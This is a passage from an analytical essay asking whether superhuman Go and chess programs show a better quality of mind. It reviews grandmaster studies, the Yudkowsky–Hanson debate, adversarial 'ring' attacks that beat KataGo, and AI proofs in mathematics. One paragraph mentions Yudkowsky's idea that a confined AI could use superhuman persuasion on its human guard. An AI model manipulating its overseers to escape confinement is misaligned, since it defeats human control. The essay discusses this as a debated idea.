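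The study is too small to establish much more than that. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves. The study had no control group that practiced on ordinary difficult puzzles, which would have helped to rule that out. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so someone who got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves would have scored higher without necessarily playing better chess.

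The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, so the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but it is less than three standard errors from zero.

If the gain is real, AlphaZero had knowledge that world-class players lacked but could partly learn from a few examples. The study couldn't have found knowledge that people are unable to learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. The concepts they discarded don't show that such knowledge exists either, since a concept could fail the filters by being useless or applying to only one position.

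### What Go professionals learned from the programs

Go players have been running a much larger and less controlled version of this experiment since strong programs became public in 2017. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, cites a study that found the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until then, but rose by more than half a percentage point within a year. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and younger players improved the most. Players doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly over the same period, which suggests that the programs caused the change.

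Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied both the quality and the novelty of professionals' moves. According to the same review, they found that more novel play was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived, so professionals were not simply playing their old moves more carefully.

Some of the improvement may just be copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that players copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. A player can memorise a good opening without understanding why it works, and researchers who use a program to judge moves would still count it as an improvement.

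Even with these lessons, people still play worse than the programs. Shin Jin-seo has studied the programs for years and still played KataGo with two extra stones. Part of the gap is surely search, since KataGo was searching throughout the match. Another part could be knowledge that people could learn piece by piece, but not all of it in one lifetime.

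## What skill at board games shows about intelligence in general

AlphaGo and AlphaZero seem to have learned things about their games that nobody knew. Getting from there to quality superintelligence takes a longer argument, which has three premises:

1. The programs know things about Go and chess that people did not know.
2. This gap is a difference in the quality of thinking, beyond any difference in speed or practice.
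3. Such differences are also possible in domains richer than board games, and are larger there.

If all three premises are true, a mind vastly smarter than ours across most domains is possible. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles, which is some evidence for the first premise. The other two need arguments that can't be based on board game results.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo's wins

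*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky 2016) gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI. He wrote the piece after the second game of the match and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third.

Professionals couldn't tell who was ahead during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and gains nothing from winning by twenty points instead of half a point, so it may give up territory that people would count as a lead. Yudkowsky suspected that the positions only looked balanced, and that Lee's chances had been falling steadily through small errors nobody recognised. For all anyone knew, he wrote, AlphaGo could have won even if Lee had started with a one-stone advantage.

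If that was right, people should stop trying to spot the program's mistakes. Someone who prefers move X when AlphaGo plays Y should conclude that X is worse than it looked or Y is better, just as someone who thinks a share price is obviously wrong should suspect their own reasoning. Yudkowsky calls this property "instrumental efficiency". A program can have it without playing perfectly, as long as people can't tell where its play falls short.

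He then distinguishes two reasons why people fail to foresee a program's moves. In "cognitive uncontainability", the program searches more possibilities than a person has time to consider, and chooses a move the person didn't consider. In "strong cognitive uncontainability", people see the move but can't recognise it as good, because they lack the knowledge to predict its effects.

His example of the strong kind is a person in the 11th century who wants to know how people in the 21st will cool their houses. This person has enough computing power to consider an enormous number of designs, but has to judge them by 11th-century knowledge. Running water through the house and letting it evaporate might look promising, by analogy with sweat. The diagram of an air conditioner would look stupid no matter how many designs the person considered, because the person doesn't know how the pressure of a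 gas relates to its heat.

Yudkowsky argues that Go shows the strong kind on a small scale. He expects less of it in Go than between the two centuries, because people know the rules of Go completely. In complicated domains whose rules people only partly know, he expects more "magic", his term for solutions whose workings people couldn't foresee even if told exactly what the AI would do. He suggests that the brain of a person guarding a confined AI is such a domain, so a superhuman attempt at persuasion should look much stranger to us than a superhuman Go move.

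AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the post. The earlier games might have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few really were stupid. He used "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand and exploit, and conceded that it might be wider than he had thought. He maintained that chess programs had left that stage years earlier.

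### Missing knowledge and quality of mind

The air conditioner example is awkward to use as evidence of quality superintelligence, because people in the 11th century had essentially the same brains as people today. They lacked a thousand years of accumulated discoveries, so a gap of the strong kind can exist between minds of equal quality. An 11th-century scholar could probably learn enough physics to understand the diagram.

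A move that baffles experts could mean that the program knows more than they do without thinking any better. Knowledge that people couldn't acquire even with good teaching would be stronger evidence of a difference in quality of thinking. So far, the evidence from games suggests otherwise, since grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's reasoning once they had seen it, and Go professionals absorbed many of the programs' ideas within a few years.

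Go also differs from the example in a way that Yudkowsky only partly allows for. The person in the 11th century doesn't know the laws of physics, so no amount of calculation would reveal what the machine does. A Go player knows every rule and, with unlimited calculation, could confirm that a good move is good. Every case of strong uncontainability in Go therefore reduces, in principle, to the ordinary kind. But no physical computer could search Go to the end, so any player has to rely on judgment in place of most of the calculation, as AlphaGo does. The missing knowledge then looks like a very good summary of calculation that nobody has time to do.

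The philosopher Marta Halina argues in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of mental scenario-building, in which an animal tries out actions in its head before it acts. Comparative psychologists use this as one standard for deciding whether an animal has solved a problem creatively. Halina therefore disagrees with critics who say that AlphaGo merely searches, who tend to treat search as the opposite of insight. But she finds that AlphaGo lacks generality across domains. An animal that solves problems creatively can use what it learned in one setting to deal with another, whereas AlphaGo only plays Go.

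### Fixed rules and narrow scope

Board games suit machine learning unusually well. A program can simulate them perfectly from their fixed rules, play millions of games using only computing power, and learn from each result. No one can simulate running a company or raising a child that accurately or that many times, and neither has a clear final score.

This objection and Yudkowsky's prediction of more "magic" could both be right, because the objection is about how a machine could get far above human ability and the prediction is about how much room there is above it. There may be far better ways of running a company than anyone has found, but AlphaGo's success gives little reason to think that self-play would find them.

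Yudkowsky also counted AlphaGo as evidence in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that a single AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a Go program has about the same range of abilities as an ordinary software product, and that small teams with a good idea sometimes greatly improve a single product. He argued that an AI with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy would have a range more like a nation's, and that nations grow much more steadily because each innovation is small compared with the whole.

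Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their argument in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, by Yudkowsky, stressed that the program was stronger than its predecessor despite having a simpler design and discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". But people had needed centuries to learn the same closed system, and he thought that if Hanson was right, their accumulated expertise should have been harder for the machine to surpass. Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed for general AI.

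Their dispute is mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether one developer could pull far ahead, so settling it wouldn't show whether a quality superintelligence is possible. Hanson's point about range still matters, though. AlphaZero's training method worked for three games, which is some evidence that the method is general. But each game needed its own trained network, and the one for Go can't play chess. People choose the problem for these programs and define what counts as solving it, and a general intelligence would have to do much of that itself.

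### Is chess an exception?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is a poor guide to other work. They say that human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people in only a few real tasks, and that more intelligence can't remove the errors that remain because the world is unpredictable. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction contradicts Yudkowsky's example of the guard.

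In a reply in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens draws the opposite lesson from chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later, after which people dismissed chess as a matter of brute force. Kasparov then promoted teams of a human and a computer, but by around 2013 the human no longer had anything to add. oliviahelens expects the claim that other tasks are different to be proved wrong in the same way.

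This history is a good reason to distrust confident statements about what machines will never do. But it doesn't show that other tasks resemble chess, where machines turned out to be able to play far better than the best humans. The reply says that language models have passed the median member of the public at forecasting, and cites a projection that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which fails only if models come to do much better than trained people.

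The reply's example of predicting protein structures is more telling. According to the reply, people had been stuck at about 40% accuracy, while DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Biology isn't a game, and there was evidently plenty of room for improvement. But AlphaFold too had right answers to train on, because laboratories had already determined a large archive of structures. The researchers it overtook were also using their own software.

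Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, compares chess with arithmetic in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025). A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess programs are also much better than the best human players, but by a far smaller margin. Newman says this is because brains handle the patterns in chess fairly well, but the game is hard enough to predict that exploring thousands of lines still helps even a player with very good judgment.

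Search combined with hand-written scoring rules was enough for chess programs to overtake people by a wide margin. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person when it lost to AlphaZero in 2017, and it did not adopt a neural network until 2020. Newman is therefore wrong that computers began to beat people easily only after neural networks gave chess programs some judgment as well. Since a program can beat people without superior judgment, the case for such judgment has to rest on how AlphaZero beat Stockfish.

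Newman's comparison also casts doubt on the idea that the gap between machines and people grows as domains get richer. The gap is far larger in arithmetic than in chess, although arithmetic is much simpler, and nobody concludes that a calculator has a superior quality of mind. In the richest tasks he considers, such as running a company, machines were still behind people when he wrote. He nevertheless sees no evidence that people are near a limit in anything. He argues that evolution didn't select us for scientific research, and that the achievements of someone like Einstein suggest there is further to go. This is a reasonable argument that better minds are possible, but it hardly depends on board games.

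### Blind spots in Go programs

The Kasparov Window has stayed open in Go much longer than Yudkowsky's original post implied. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and that network didn't change while the attacker learned. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it.

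The attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A group in Go is captured when no empty point is left next to it. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although a reasonably good human player would see the danger. More search helped only partly, since the attacker still won most games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

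KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made examples of such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
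| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new variations on the ring.

One could treat this as only a problem of reliability. An attacker that can play millions of games against an opponent that never learns from them would probably find a weakness in anybody, and nobody has tested a grandmaster under those conditions. People also have persistent blind spots, such as optical illusions that still work on someone who knows the trick.

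Capture is the most basic rule of Go, and it applies to a group of any shape. A player who understood it as a general rule would apply it to a ring-shaped group. KataGo seems to have learned which groups are safe among the shapes that come up in self-play, and retraining extended its knowledge to more shapes without giving it the general rule. This is evidence against its understanding of capture specifically, and the failure is hard to dismiss as a rare mistake. KataGo can still judge ordinary positions better than any professional, so a system can be well above human level in most of a domain and below amateur level in part of it.

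The result is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about instrumental efficiency. An amateur who thinks KataGo's ring is in danger is right and should not defer to the program. Even in chess, Stockfish rates some positions as winning that a person can see at a glance are drawn. People found these errors because games have definite results and researchers could play as many as they liked. If superhuman programs in richer domains make similar errors, people will find it harder to tell those errors from actions that are too clever to follow.

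### Proofs by general models

In 2026 general AI models began to solve famous problems outside games. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers that fully or partially solved 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 its model had attempted. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026) suggests that the closest precedent for mathematicians' shock is what Go professionals went through after AlphaGo. These results weaken the objection that AI makes superhuman discoveries only in games, though in mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check the answer. The results could also have come from something other than a better quality of mind. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein 2026), by a DeepMind researcher, lists better coordination among many AI agents as one of four routes to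 superintelligence, which is closer to Bostrom's collective form.

The dispute over search and insight also arises over AI mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's results took about three hours of ordinary computing each on average, which rules out huge teams of agents, and that only 21% were counterexamples, the kind of result most open to trial and error. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to understand. But some of the ideas are familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite tricks in the "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. A model that knows the whole literature can try a specialist's trick in fields the specialist has never worked in. That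 could be a matter of breadth and speed, though a person who did the same would get credit for insight. Mathematicians can study the proofs for as long as they like, and if they come to understand them, the models' lead will resemble the one we have over people in the 11th century. A proof that experts could check line by line but never understand, even after years of study, would be better evidence of a different quality of mind.
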